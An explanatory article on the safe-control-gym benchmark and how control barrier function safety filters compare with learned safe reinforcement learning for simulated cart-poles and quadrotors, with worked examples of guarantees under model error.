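# safe-control-gym and the comparison of control-theoretic safety filters with learned safe reinforcement learning

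## The safe control problem and three grades of guarantee

Safe control is the part of control engineering that deals with machines that must do a job without breaking fixed limits. For example, a car has to stay in its lane, and a drone has to avoid walls. Two research communities work on the problem. Control theorists derive a controller from equations that describe the robot. Researchers in reinforcement learning (RL) let a program try actions, score the results, and adjust the program until it scores well. A safety filter can combine the two approaches. It checks each action a controller proposes and, if the action would lead to a broken limit, changes it as little as possible.

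In *safe-control-gym* (2021), Yuan, Hall and colleagues at the University of Toronto introduced an open-source benchmark that runs methods from control theory and reinforcement learning on the same simulated robots: a cart that balances a pole, and quadrotors (drones with four rotors) that move along a vertical line or in a vertical plane. Users set the constraints and add disturbances, so they can compare a classical controller, a learned policy, and a policy with a safety filter under the same conditions.

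These methods differ mainly in how much their designers can guarantee and under what assumptions, which comparing scores alone would not show.

### A quadrotor under a ceiling

The simplest robot in the benchmark, a quadrotor that only moves up and down, is enough to introduce the vocabulary. In this example it weighs 27 g, the takeoff weight listed in Bitcraze's *Datasheet Crazyflie 2.1* for a research drone nine centimetres across.

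The *state* x collects what anyone predicting the drone's next move needs to know: here the height z and the vertical velocity ż. The *input* u is what the controller can set, here the total thrust T of the rotors. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns the present state and input into the next state. For this drone Yuan and colleagues use Newton's second law,

z̈ = T/m − g,

where z̈ is the vertical acceleration, m the mass and g = 9.81 m/s² the pull of gravity. A thrust of mg, about 0.265 N, makes the drone hover.

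An onboard computer runs at 50 Hz: every 0.02 s it reads the state, sets a thrust and holds it until the next reading. Over one such step the acceleration a = T/m − g stays constant, so

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + 0.02 żₖ + 0.0002 a and żₖ₊₁ = żₖ + 0.02 a.

A *policy*, which control engineers usually call a controller, is a function from states to inputs. A *cost* measures how badly the policy does its task, for instance by adding up squared distances from a target height. A *reward* is a cost with the sign reversed, and Yuan and colleagues build the reward for their learning agents by negating the cost that their classical controllers minimise. A *constraint* is a limit on states or inputs in the form c(x, u) ≤ 0. If there is a ceiling at 1 m, the constraint is z − 1 ≤ 0. We also assume that the rotors can produce anything from zero thrust to 0.53 N, twice the drone's weight, but cannot pull the drone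 downwards.

Suppose this drone has a bad policy, trained in a simulator with no ceiling and rewarded for climbing fast, that outputs 0.40 N at every step regardless of the state. This accelerates the drone upward at 5.0 m/s², so it gains 0.1 m/s per step. Starting from rest at height zero, it hits the ceiling after 0.63 s, in the 32nd step, at 3.2 m/s.

Stepping in at the ceiling would be far too late. The hardest braking available is to switch the rotors off and let gravity do the work, and a drone rising at speed ż then coasts up a further ż²/(2g). So a rising drone can still stay under the ceiling only if

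z + ż²/(2g) ≤ 1.

A drone at 0.9 m rising at 2 m/s still satisfies the constraint, but it will coast another 0.20 m, and no controller can prevent the collision. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gives the general distinction. The constraint set contains every state that is not a failure now, whereas a safe set contains only states from which the robot can avoid failure for all future time. The mathematical property behind a safe set is *control invariance*, which means that from every state in the set, some allowed input keeps the next state in the set. The bad policy takes the drone out of its largest safe set at a height of 0.66 m, a third of a metre before it violates the constraint.

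### Knowledge from a model, knowledge from data

The stopping rule took one line of algebra and no test flights, and it covers states that the drone has never visited. Control theory usually works this way. An RL algorithm starts without m, g or the equation. It runs the drone through *episodes*, each a stretch of flight from some starting state, records how much reward each action earned, and shifts the policy towards the actions that earned more. It can therefore be used where nobody can write down good equations. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes the same trade-off, in which the model-driven approach gives guarantees for known operating conditions, while the data-driven approach adapts readily to new conditions but sacrifices formal guarantees.

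Learning from reward also causes safety problems during training. An agent with no prior knowledge of a ceiling discovers it by hitting it. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) point out in *Safety Filtering While Training* that even when the training objective includes the constraints, the algorithm may have to violate them to learn a safe policy. These violations are tolerable in a simulator but expensive on hardware.

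### Three safety levels

The review by Brunke and colleagues in the *Annual Review of Control, Robotics, and Autonomous Systems* sorts safety guarantees into three levels, with level III the strongest.

**Level III, hard constraints.** For every constraint and every time step k from 0 to the end of the task N,

c(xₖ, uₖ) ≤ 0.

The drone is at or below 1 m at every step, without exception.

**Level II, probabilistic constraints.** At every time step,

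Pr[c(xₖ, uₖ) ≤ 0] ≥ p,

for a stated p between 0 and 1. Setting p = 1 gives back the hard constraint. The words "at every time step" matter a good deal here. A minute of flight at 50 Hz has 3,000 steps, so a guarantee with p = 0.99 is compatible with an average of 30 steps per minute above the ceiling. Hsu and colleagues write down a much stronger probabilistic condition, in which the probability of having no failure at any time is at least 1 − δ, for a small chosen δ. Someone who reads "99% safe" in a paper needs to check which of these the authors proved.

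**Level I, soft constraints.** Here the method only encourages the robot to respect the limit, and there are two common ways of doing so. One relaxes the constraint to c(xₖ, uₖ) ≤ ε, with ε ≥ 0, and adds a penalty to the cost that grows with ε. The ceiling becomes a line that the drone may cross at a price. The other bounds an average over whole trajectories,

E[Σ c(xₖ, uₖ)] ≤ d,

where E is the expected value, the sum runs over the steps of an episode, and d is a budget. Constrained reinforcement learning generally works with this second version.

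A limit on average cost rules out little. Let the constraint cost be 1 for each step above the ceiling and 0 otherwise, with a budget of one step per flight. A policy that exceeds the ceiling for one step in every flight meets the budget, and so does one that flies 99 clean flights and then spends two seconds above the ceiling on the hundredth. A bound on an average can be proved as rigorously as any other, so "soft" describes what is guaranteed, not the strength of the proof. But if the ceiling is made of concrete, the average is the wrong quantity to bound. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that expected-cost constraints cannot guarantee individual actions, so a robot still needs something that checks each command.

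How strong a guarantee needs to be depends on the consequences of failure. Hsu and colleagues consider a probabilistic guarantee reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner, where rare failures may be acceptable. They are more wary of it for self-driving cars, where dangerous events are rare almost by definition and can fall within the permitted failure rate.

### The nominal model and its error

All three levels refer to the real robot, and nobody has exact equations for the real robot. What a designer has is a *nominal model*, written f̄, which is the set of equations the controller or filter uses for its predictions. Brunke and colleagues split the true dynamics into this known part and an unknown remainder. In the notation of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues,

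xₖ₊₁ = f̄(xₖ, uₖ) + wₖ.

The *model mismatch* w is the difference between the next state the nominal model predicts and the actual next state. It includes the effects of wrong parameters, neglected physics and outside disturbances such as wind.

The effect of a wrong mass is easy to compute. Bitcraze's *Crazyflie 2.1+* product page gives a takeoff weight of 29 g for the successor to the 27 g drone, and an engineer could easily copy the newer figure into the model of the older drone. At a thrust of 0.40 N, the model would then predict an acceleration of 4.0 m/s², while the drone's actual acceleration would be 5.0 m/s². After one step, the predicted velocity is too low by 0.02 m/s and the predicted height by 0.2 mm. If the model predicts half a second ahead without a fresh measurement, the errors grow to 0.5 m/s and 13 cm.

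Every guarantee depends on an assumption about w. Without one, for any thrust, some value of w would put the drone above the ceiling at the next step, so no input would be provably safe. For a hard guarantee, the designer usually assumes that w stays within a bounded set W containing every error that can occur. For a probabilistic guarantee, the designer typically assumes a distribution for w. The proof then shows that the constraint holds if w satisfies the assumption, but it gives no evidence that w does so in the physical world.

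Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, call this the fundamental limitation of any model-based safety analysis. They describe the resulting dilemma: if the bounds are too narrow, the proof may not apply to the robot, but widening them too far shrinks the safe set. The ceiling example illustrates the second problem. A drone climbing at 2.5 m/s needs 0.32 m to stop in still air. If the designer allows for updraughts that add up to 5 m/s² of acceleration, the drone needs 0.65 m. If the allowance exceeds 9.81 m/s², no state is safe, because such a draught would lift the drone even with its rotors off.

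Fisac and colleagues also showed the first problem on a real quadrotor learning to fly vertically close to the ground. When they switched on a fan that the model did not include, the drone could hit the ground even under a safety policy designed for worst-case errors, because the fan's disturbance was larger than the worst case in the analysis. To address this, they compared the model's predictions with measurements during flight and made the drone retreat when the two disagreed.

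Hsu and colleagues argue that a safety guarantee specifies the conditions under which a certain class of failure will not happen, rather than promising absolute safety. Engineers of self-driving cars similarly specify the roads and weather their system is for. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) takes the same position for industrial safety standards. Disturbances beyond the specification either fall outside the analysis, or the designer must show that they are sufficiently improbable. This is a fair answer to the objection that guarantees with so many conditions are not worth much, but somebody still has to find out whether the bound is right. Brunke and colleagues list this among the open problems because it is hard to verify such assumptions before the robot operates.

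### What a safety filter does

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors. At each step it takes the proposed input and solves a small optimisation problem: find the allowed input u closest to the proposed one such that f̄(x, u) + w lies in a safe set Ω for every w in W. If the proposed input already qualifies, it goes through unchanged. Safe training instead alters the policy itself through rewards and penalties, and its success is judged by the finished policy's average behaviour. A filter leaves the policy and its task objective alone, acts on every command, and gives the same protection to a badly trained policy as to a good one. However, it needs a model, an error bound and a safe set, which training can do without. For the vertical drone the safe set took one line of algebra, but Hsu and colleagues put the limit of the general numerical method at about six continuous state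 variables, which is why much of the literature uses less computationally demanding constructions such as control barrier functions and predictive filters. As *FAITH* (2026) points out, the smallest change to an action is also not necessarily the best one for the task, and if no admissible action exists, the optimisation does not identify the least harmful one.

Suppose the drone's nominal model is exact and Ω is the set given by the stopping rule. The filter leaves the first 25 commands of 0.40 N unchanged, which brings the drone to 0.63 m at 2.5 m/s. A 26th would put it in a state from which it coasts to 1.02 m, so the filter lowers that command to 0.29 N, the largest thrust that keeps the next state in Ω. It then allows only zero thrust for about a quarter of a second, until the drone comes to rest at the ceiling. Meanwhile, the policy keeps outputting 0.40 N and the filter keeps cutting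 it, which can lead to the rapid switching known as chattering.

If the filter's model instead uses the wrong mass, 29 g, and assumes no error, the filter allows 0.31 N at the 26th step. The real drone is 2 g lighter than the model, so it accelerates more than predicted and coasts to 1.004 m, breaking the hard constraint by 4 mm. If the designer had kept the wrong mass but allowed for an error of 2 g either way, the filter would have chosen 0.29 N again and the drone would have stayed below 1 m.

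## What safe-control-gym simulates and measures

The vertical drone is the easiest of the three robots in the original safe-control-gym. All the results Yuan and colleagues reported in 2021 come from the other two, the cart-pole and the quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane.

### The cart-pole and the planar quadrotor

The *cart-pole* is a cart on a straight track with a pole hinged to it. Its state has four numbers: the cart's position x and velocity ẋ, and the pole's angle θ from the vertical and angular velocity θ̇. The only input is a horizontal force F on the cart. For a cart of mass M and a pole of mass m and length 2l, the equations of motion without friction are

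θ̈ = [g sin θ − cos θ (F + m l θ̇² sin θ)/(M + m)] / [l (4/3 − m cos² θ/(M + m))],

ẍ = [F + m l (θ̇² sin θ − θ̈ cos θ)] / (M + m).

The term g sin θ makes the robot unstable, because the further the pole leans, the harder gravity pulls it over. With a 1 kg cart and a 0.1 kg pole one metre long, the lean of a falling pole doubles about every 0.17 s. Pushing the cart in the direction of the lean counteracts this. Because l is in the denominator, long poles fall more slowly than short ones, which is why a broomstick is easier to balance than a pencil.

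The *2D quadrotor* has six state numbers: horizontal position x, height z, pitch angle θ and the rate of change of each. Its inputs are the thrusts T₁ and T₂ of two pairs of rotors, one on each side. If m is now the mass of the drone, I its moment of inertia and d the effective lever arm of the rotors, then

ẍ = sin θ (T₁ + T₂)/m,

z̈ = cos θ (T₁ + T₂)/m − g,

θ̈ = (T₂ − T₁) d/I.

This drone has no sideways thruster, so it must first tilt to move right. Tilting reduces its lift, so steering away from a wall can bring it closer to the floor.

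Yuan and colleagues wanted systems complex enough to expose a controller's weaknesses but simple enough for readers to interpret the comparison. Control and reinforcement learning researchers have both used the cart-pole since the mid-1980s. The drone's dynamics are linear when it moves only vertically but nonlinear when it moves in a plane, so a method that relies on a linear model should do worse on the planar task. The cart-pole is also *non-minimum phase*, meaning that it must first move in the wrong direction. To travel right without dropping the pole, the cart first moves left, which tips the pole to the right, and then moves right to stay under it. A cart at rest exactly on its left-hand limit can therefore balance the pole there indefinitely, but it cannot leave without first crossing the limit.

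### Tasks, cost and reward

There are two tasks. In *stabilisation* the robot has to stay at a fixed point, such as a hover or an upright pole, and the software supplies the state and input that hold it there. In *trajectory tracking* it has to follow a moving reference in the shape of a circle, sine wave, figure-eight or square. Write eₖ for the difference between the state and its reference at step k, and vₖ for the same difference in the input. The cost of an episode of L steps is

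J = ½ Σ eₖᵀ Q eₖ + ½ Σ vₖᵀ R vₖ,

where the first sum runs from 0 to L, the second from 0 to L − 1, and the user chooses the weight matrices Q and R. Being twice as far from the reference costs four times as much.

The learning agents receive −J as their reward and the target position as part of their observation. The cart-pole also has an alternative reward from the older RL literature, which gives one point for every step the pole stays up.

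J has no term for constraints, so it is the same whether a drone strays 1 cm through a wall or 1 cm in a harmless direction. An agent trained on this reward therefore gets no information about the constraints unless the experimenter adds a penalty or passes the agent's actions through a safety filter.

The reward has also changed over time. *A Feasible Lyapunov Actor Penalty for Soft Actor Critic* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) gives the benchmark's reward as exp(−cₖ), where cₖ is the quadratic cost of one step. Each step now earns between zero and one point, so a perfect flight of 250 steps earns 250. Under the earlier reward, the negated cost, each step loses points, so an agent can score higher by crashing early if a crash ends the episode. The exponential removes that incentive, but it flattens far from the reference, so the agents no longer optimise quite the same quantity as LQR. Scores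 from papers that use different versions of the reward are not comparable.

### Three additions to the Gym interface

OpenAI's *Gym* is the standard way to connect a learning algorithm to a simulator, and it consists essentially of two functions. `reset` starts an episode and returns the first observation. `step` takes an action, advances the simulation, and returns a new observation, a reward, a flag for the end of the episode, and a dictionary of extra information. PPO and SAC need only these functions, but computing an LQR gain or a safe set requires the equations of motion, which Gym does not provide.

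Yuan and colleagues therefore added *symbolic dynamics*. They wrote the equations above and the cost in CasADi, an open-source package that stores formulas symbolically and can differentiate them exactly. The environment returns these expressions to the controller at every reset. LQR uses the first derivatives to build its linear approximation, and a CBF filter uses CasADi to compute how fast its barrier function changes.

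safe-control-gym also provides constraints in symbolic form. Earlier RL environments had constraints, but not symbolic ones. The user can put linear, bounded or quadratic limits on the state, the input or both, and a controller can read each limit as a formula c(x, u) ≤ 0 before it acts. After every step, the dictionary of extra information also contains the value of each constraint. A predictive filter can build the formula into its optimisation, while an RL algorithm that handles constraints only through penalties can use the value after the step.

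The last addition is a set of *disturbances* that a user specifies in a configuration file, so that another laboratory can repeat the test:

- a random starting state
- random masses, pole length or moment of inertia
- white noise, a step or an impulse on the action, after it has left the controller
- the same on the measurement, before it reaches the controller
- an outside force, for instance wind, or a second agent trained to make the first one fail

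A disturbance force can be a severe test of a controller. The cart-pole set-up in *Fuz-RL* (2026) allows control inputs between −1 and 1 and a disturbance force between −0.5 and 0.5, and limits the pole's lean to 0.2 rad.

### One control step

In this example, the cart-pole has the masses given above and is controlled at 50 Hz. The pole is one metre long, leans 0.1 rad to the right and is momentarily at rest. A PPO agent proposes forces, and a model-based filter checks them.

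The agent receives the four state numbers and the target, and its neural network turns them into a force, such as 2 N to the right. The agent has no equations and no list of constraints.

The filter receives the same four numbers and the proposed 2 N. It has had the equations and constraint formulas since the start of the episode. If the experimenter has deliberately given it a model with the wrong pole length, 1.5 m, the model predicts an angular acceleration of −0.89 rad/s², so the pole should be swinging back at 0.018 rad/s after 0.02 s. The filter therefore classifies the 2 N as safe and lets it through.

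The software adds any disturbance the configuration file specifies and passes the force to PyBullet, an open-source physics engine. PyBullet simulates the actual motion in steps of one millisecond, twenty for each control step, using the true pole length. The true acceleration is about −1.33 rad/s², and the pole ends the step swinging back at 0.027 rad/s. The model mismatch w in this component is 0.009 rad/s, and the filter can detect it only by comparing its prediction with the next measurement.

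The error is harmless here because the pole recovers faster than the model predicted. It would have been dangerous if the agent had proposed no force, because the pole would have fallen at 1.58 rad/s² when the model predicted only 1.05 rad/s².

Finally, the environment returns the new state, the reward and the constraint values. The agent uses the reward to improve its policy during training, but the filter does not use the reward.

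The benchmark is useful for studying safety guarantees because the equations a controller uses are separate from the physics engine that moves the robot. If PyBullet integrated the CasADi formulas, every filter would have a perfect model, and its proof would hold automatically. The equations and the engine are both still software, however, and PyBullet doesn't simulate worn bearings or sagging batteries unless someone programs them in.

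### Controllers, filters and metrics

The 2021 paper and the project's later documentation between them describe the following methods.

| Group | Methods | Treatment of constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Classical feedback | PID (reacts to the present error), LQR, iterative LQR | none |
| Predictive control | linear MPC, nonlinear MPC, GP-MPC | part of every plan |
| Model-free RL | PPO, SAC, DDPG | none built in |
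| Robust RL | RARL, RAP (training against an adversary) | none built in |
| Safe RL | PPO with a safety layer | learned one-step model |
| Safety filters | MPSC, CBF, CBF with a neural-network correction | check on every action |

Yuan and colleagues compare these methods on several measures, including *tracking error*, the root-mean-square distance from the reference. For cart-pole stabilisation they compute it over the whole state, which mixes metres with radians, and for the planar quadrotor they use only position.

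*Training data* is measured in seconds of simulated time rather than computing time or the number of updates. At 50 Hz, the 24,000 training steps in Kushwaha and Biron's Lyapunov study are eight minutes of flight (480 s). This unit makes sense for robotics because collecting data on hardware wears it out. But it leaves out the work of deriving the equations, and that omission favours the model-based methods. According to a May 2025 copy of the project's documentation kept by Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, the quadrotor simulation with constraints and disturbances runs 7.6 times faster than real time on a laptop, so an hour of simulated practice takes about eight minutes.

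The main safety measure is the *share of time in violation*, the fraction of steps on which some constraint is broken. It counts a drone 4 mm over its limit the same as one 40 cm over. It can also be low even when many episodes contain a short violation. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, report both steps and episodes for SAC agents tracking a reference with the cart-pole. The agents were in violation on 5.3% of steps, but 58% of episodes contained a violation of the position or angle limit. The episode figure matters more if a single violation breaks the robot.

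A score of zero violations is still far from a hard guarantee, because fifty independent episodes without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of almost 6% per episode. The score also does not cover starting states or disturbances that the experimenter left out. Yuan and colleagues test *robustness* separately, by changing the pole length or adding noise to the action and recording how performance degrades. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, a Toronto work on the same suite, adds transfer performance as a safety metric.

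### The difference from Safety Gym

RL researchers more often know safety benchmarks like Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019. Its point robots, cars and quadrupeds have to reach goals, push boxes and press buttons without touching hazards. Safety-Gymnasium, from 2023, adds more robots and tasks. Both return a cost alongside the reward at each step, and the agent usually has to keep the expected total cost below a limit, which is a soft constraint. Neither suite gives the agent equations of motion or symbolic constraints, so someone has to derive or learn a model before using LQR, MPC or a CBF filter.

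Kushwaha and Biron used both safe-control-gym and Safety-Gymnasium in their Koopman study. They built CBF filters on models learned from recorded motion, with a margin meant to cover the model's error on 95% of steps. On two walking and running robots from Safety-Gymnasium, the margin typically covered only 64% and 53% of steps after the policies were trained, even with an improved data-collection method.

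safe-control-gym's own equations made it possible to test whether the learned model caused the filters' failures under changed masses and delays. Their one-step error was 10 to 1,000 times smaller than the learned model's, but the filters failed about as often when using them, except on a lighter 3D quadrotor. The failures were therefore mostly due to the disturbances and limited thrust. Safety-Gymnasium supplies no equations for such a check, but it offers more variety, including legged robots and worlds with obstacles, which safe-control-gym lacks.

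### The software since 2021

Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of safe-control-gym* lists five releases, including separate snapshots of the code behind the 2021 survey and the benchmark paper. Readers can therefore rerun the published experiments on the version that produced them. Yuan and colleagues' repository reached version 1.0.0 in October 2024.

By May 2025 the documentation covered a 3D quadrotor that flies a figure-eight and optional support for acados, a package that solves MPC problems quickly. The software now depends on Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Gym. The documented safety filters are still MPSC, CBF and the neural-network CBF. Newer filters, such as the Koopman one, come from researchers who use the benchmark for their own work. The project is small, and two people, Federico Pizarro Bejarano and Jacopo Panerati, made about two thirds of the commits in the safe-control-gym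 repository.

The benchmark is also connected to hardware through a robot competition. According to the task description in Ecosyste.ms' *IROS 2022 Safe Robot Learning Competition*, entrants had to design a controller that flies a Crazyflie quadrotor through a series of gates to a target despite uncertain mass, inertia, wind and gate positions. The organisers scored both safety and speed and invited control and RL entries.

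Research groups were still using the benchmark in 2026 and found problems with its default settings. In the Koopman study, Kushwaha and Biron found that the software silently replaced their starting states for the quadrotor with its own defaults. As a result, about a third of the 2D episodes and two thirds of the 3D episodes began outside the angle limit, a violation no filter could prevent. The default 3D figure-eight was also faulty, because a drone that followed it perfectly would break the velocity limit on 41% of steps, so better tracking worsened the safety score. Kushwaha and Biron restored their own starting states, shrank the figure-eight to 70% of its size and repeated the whole study. They then withdrew an earlier claim that their filter had cut violations in quadrotor tracking by 96.8%.

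A comparison between a classical controller with the full range of thrust and an agent restricted to a small part of that range would mostly measure the difference in thrust. In the Lyapunov study, the benchmark's normalised actions cover only 10% either side of hover thrust, far less than the rotors can deliver. With that range, the 27 g drone from the ceiling example could brake at only about 1 m/s² and would need 3.2 m to stop from 2.5 m/s, instead of 0.32 m. The planar drone could not tilt beyond about 25° without losing height. The study's tracking task, a circle of one metre radius every five seconds, requires an acceleration of 1.6 m/s², or 16% of gravity. Kushwaha and Biron found that the required inputs lay outside the permitted range for 57% of the circle, and they had to re-centre the range on the thrust the manoeuvre needs. When they clipped the benchmark's own PID controller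 to the range they gave the learners, it failed in every quadrotor episode.

A careful user can correct these faults, but other limits come from the design. The robots have between two and twelve state variables. The planar quadrotor, with six, is already at Hsu and colleagues' limit for computing safe sets numerically, and a humanoid has many times more. The controller also receives the state directly, with at most some added noise. A real drone has to estimate its position from cameras or other sensors, which can fail in ways that white noise does not imitate. Yuan and colleagues deliberately left vision to other simulators. The standard tasks also involve no contact, so the benchmark provides no evidence about robots that walk, grasp or push, whose dynamics change abruptly when they touch something.

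## Proofs for control barrier function filters

Control barrier functions (CBFs) generalize the stopping rule for the vertical drone, which applies to one robot under one ceiling. A designer looks for a function h of the state that is non-negative on a safe set, and the filter limits how quickly h may fall. This limit is an inequality on the current input, so the filter does not have to plan ahead during the flight.

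### The condition and its proof

The theory covers *control-affine* dynamics,

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where f(x) is the rate of change of the state without any input and g(x) is the effect of each input. (The function g(x) is unrelated to the gravitational constant g.) The input has to enter linearly, but the state can enter in any smooth way. The cart-pole and the quadrotors in safe-control-gym all qualify, because force and thrust appear linearly in their equations even where a sine or cosine multiplies them.

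By the chain rule, h changes at the rate ḣ = ∇h·(f + gu), where ∇h is the vector of partial derivatives of h. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, call h a control barrier function if at every state some allowed input satisfies

∇h·(f + gu) + α(h) ≥ 0.

Here α can be any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh with a constant γ > 0, and it makes the safety proof very short. The condition becomes ḣ + γh ≥ 0, so

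d/dt (e^(γt) h) = e^(γt) (ḣ + γh) ≥ 0.

The product e^(γt) h never decreases, which means that h(t) ≥ e^(−γt) h(0). If h is non-negative at the start, it stays non-negative.

For other choices of α, Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, look only at the boundary of the safe set, where h = 0 and the condition reduces to ḣ ≥ 0. A theorem Nagumo proved in the 1940s shows that the state then cannot leave the set, provided ∇h is not zero on the boundary.

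The result holds for any controller that satisfies the inequality at every state and is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the change in input is at most a constant multiple of the change in state. The guarantee is hard as long as f and g describe the real robot.

Older barrier methods required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the safe set, so a drone could never move closer to the ceiling. The term α(h) lets the drone approach, but more slowly as the margin shrinks. *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates* (Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt, 2017) uses an example with two state variables to compare a barrier function with a Lyapunov function, an older kind of certificate that keeps the state inside every one of its level sets. Going by the two formulas it reports, the barrier function certifies a region about 65% larger.

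The CBF condition is also hardly stricter than necessary. Ames and colleagues show that if any controller can keep the state inside a closed and bounded safe set, the function h describing that set satisfies the condition everywhere in the set, again provided ∇h is not zero on the boundary. The main difficulty is finding such a set.

### The quadratic program

At each moment the filter knows the state, so f, g, h and ∇h are just numbers. The condition is then linear in u, and the filter solves

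minimise ‖u − u_π‖² subject to ∇h·(f + gu) + α(h) ≥ 0,

where u_π is the input the policy proposes. This is a *quadratic program*, a problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints, which standard software solves quickly. With a single constraint and no input limits there is even a formula. Let s be the left-hand side of the constraint at u = u_π. If s ≥ 0, the filter passes u_π on unchanged. Otherwise it applies

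u = u_π − s (∇h·g)ᵀ / ‖∇h·g‖²,

which is the shortest move to the nearest input that satisfies the constraint.

*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) presents an earlier version of the theory that also uses reciprocal barriers, which grow to infinity at the edge of the safe set. Ames and colleagues usually prefer h because it is still defined outside the set. If the condition holds there too, h rises whenever it is negative, so a robot that noise has pushed out of the safe set returns to it.

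### The ceiling example

The gap 1 − z does not work as a barrier for a ceiling at 1 m, because its rate of change, −ż, does not contain thrust. Thrust affects height only through acceleration, so it first appears in the gap's second derivative. This means the gap has a *relative degree* of two. The set of states below the ceiling also isn't control-invariant.

The remedy is to include the velocity:

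h = 2(1 − z) − ż.

If a = T/m − g is the vertical acceleration, then ḣ = −2ż − a. With α(h) = 2h, the CBF condition becomes

a ≤ 4(1 − z) − 4ż.

When the drone is at a height of 0.8 m and rising at 0.3 m/s, h is 0.1 and the right-hand side is −0.4, so the filter requires a deceleration of at least 0.4 m/s². This limits the 27 g drone's thrust to 0.254 N, slightly below the 0.265 N it needs to hover. The quadratic program reduces to taking the smaller of the policy's thrust and m[g + 4(1 − z) − 4ż].

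The proof now uses the earlier argument twice. The CBF condition keeps h ≥ 0, so ż ≤ 2(1 − z). The gap 1 − z then shrinks at a rate of at most twice its own size, and by the same exponential argument it never becomes negative. Ames and colleagues extend this to any relative degree by adding one layer for each differentiation, and call the result an *exponential CBF*. Exponential CBFs are a type of high-order CBF, a wider family that can use nonlinear functions in each layer. The robot must start inside the set that each layer defines. A drone at 0.8 m rising at 0.5 m/s does not meet this requirement, because h is −0.1, although it would rise only 1.3 cm further with its rotors off.

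This h is therefore cautious. At 0.8 m it permits a speed of 0.4 m/s, compared with almost 2 m/s under the stopping rule. When the bad policy outputs a constant 0.40 N, the filter based on the stopping rule first intervenes at the 26th command, whereas the CBF filter lowers the first one to 0.373 N. With the CBF filter, the drone never exceeds 0.74 m/s and is still 9 cm below the ceiling after two seconds. In exchange, the thrust changes smoothly, without sudden braking.

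### A wrong mass

Suppose the filter's model still has a mass of 27 g, but the real drone weighs 21.6 g, 20% less. The same thrust accelerates the real drone 1.25 times as much before gravity. When the policy keeps pushing upward, the filter allows a thrust of 0.027[g + 4(1 − z) − 4ż], and the actual acceleration is

a = 1.25[g + 4(1 − z) − 4ż] − g = 0.25g + 5(1 − z) − 5ż.

The drone comes to rest where a and ż are both zero, at 1 − z = −0.05g, which is about 0.49 m above the ceiling. If the ceiling is solid, the drone hits it after 1.1 s at 0.64 m/s. The quadratic program had a solution at every step, and the solver returned no error.

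Xu and colleagues describe the general case. If a small, bounded error persists at the edge of the safe set, the filter keeps the state in a larger set, h ≥ −ε, where ε grows with the error. In the example, the model overestimates ḣ by 1.96 m/s² at the resting point. Dividing by γ = 2 gives ε = 0.98, and since h = 2(1 − z) for a drone at rest, this corresponds to the 0.49 m overshoot. The guarantee degrades gradually, but it would not prevent a collision if the height limit were a concrete ceiling.

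A *robust* CBF condition has to hold for every model within a stated error bound. If the designer knows that the mass is between 21.6 g and 27 g, the lightest drone is the worst case, because it accelerates most. The filter then limits the thrust to 0.0216[g + 4(1 − z) − 4ż]. This restores the hard guarantee for every mass in the range. However, a drone that really weighs 27 g now accelerates at

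a = 0.8[g + 4(1 − z) − 4ż] − g = −0.2g + 3.2(1 − z) − 3.2ż,

and stops about 0.61 m *below* the ceiling. It can use less than 40% of the room.

Stronger gains reduce both errors. If p replaces the 2 in h and in α, a drone that is 20% lighter than its modeled weight settles 0.2g/p² above the ceiling, or 22 cm for p = 3. But with a larger p, the drone must brake later and harder, which the rotors may not be able to do.

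### Learning the error

Instead of covering every possible mass, the filter can learn the error from flight data. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, observe that the filter does not need a better model of the whole robot. Only errors that change ḣ matter, and they always have the form

ḣ = ḣ_model + b(x) + a(x)ᵀu,

where b(x) is the part that does not depend on the input and a(x)ᵀu the part that does. For the light drone, b is zero and a is a constant, about −9.3 per kilogram, so there is only one number to learn. For most robots both are unknown functions of the state.

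Taylor and colleagues train a neural network for each. They run the robot, record h, differentiate it numerically, and fit the networks to the difference between the measured rate and the model's prediction. They then use the corrected rate in the quadratic program. Since the new controller takes the robot to states that are missing from the data, they repeat the process and pool the data from all runs. They also blend the new controller with the old one, giving the new one more weight in later runs.

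The tests used a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled balancing robot, whose mass and electrical parameters differed from the model's by up to 15%. The uncorrected filter let the barrier function h fall below zero twice. After ten training runs, the corrected filter kept it above zero. A real Segway also became safer after three runs. The neural-network CBF in safe-control-gym is based on this work.

These are good results, but the proof no longer holds after the learning step. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that safety degrades with the networks' remaining error. A network that removed nine tenths of the error would still leave the light drone 5 cm above the ceiling. If someone could show that the remaining error in ḣ never exceeds some ε, the filter could subtract ε from its estimate of ḣ and restore the hard guarantee, but ten training runs do not establish such a bound. The method also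 assumes that a CBF valid for the model is valid for the real robot, so the robot must still be able to stay safe despite the model's error. A drone above a floor violates this assumption if its payload is too heavy for its rotors.

Wang and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns a best estimate of the error and a standard deviation σ(x). Their filter is designed for the worst error within k standard deviations of the estimate. σ is large where the drone has collected little data, so the filter is strict there. As the drone collects more data, σ shrinks and the safe set can grow.

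The simulated quadrotor had 1.4 times the mass used in the model and flew in a constant wind that the model left out. It had to stay inside an ellipsoid 0.8 m wide and 1.2 m high. At first the filter allowed a vertical speed of at most 0.40 m/s at the centre. By the end of learning, this limit had risen to 1.29 m/s, and the quadrotor had never left the certified region.

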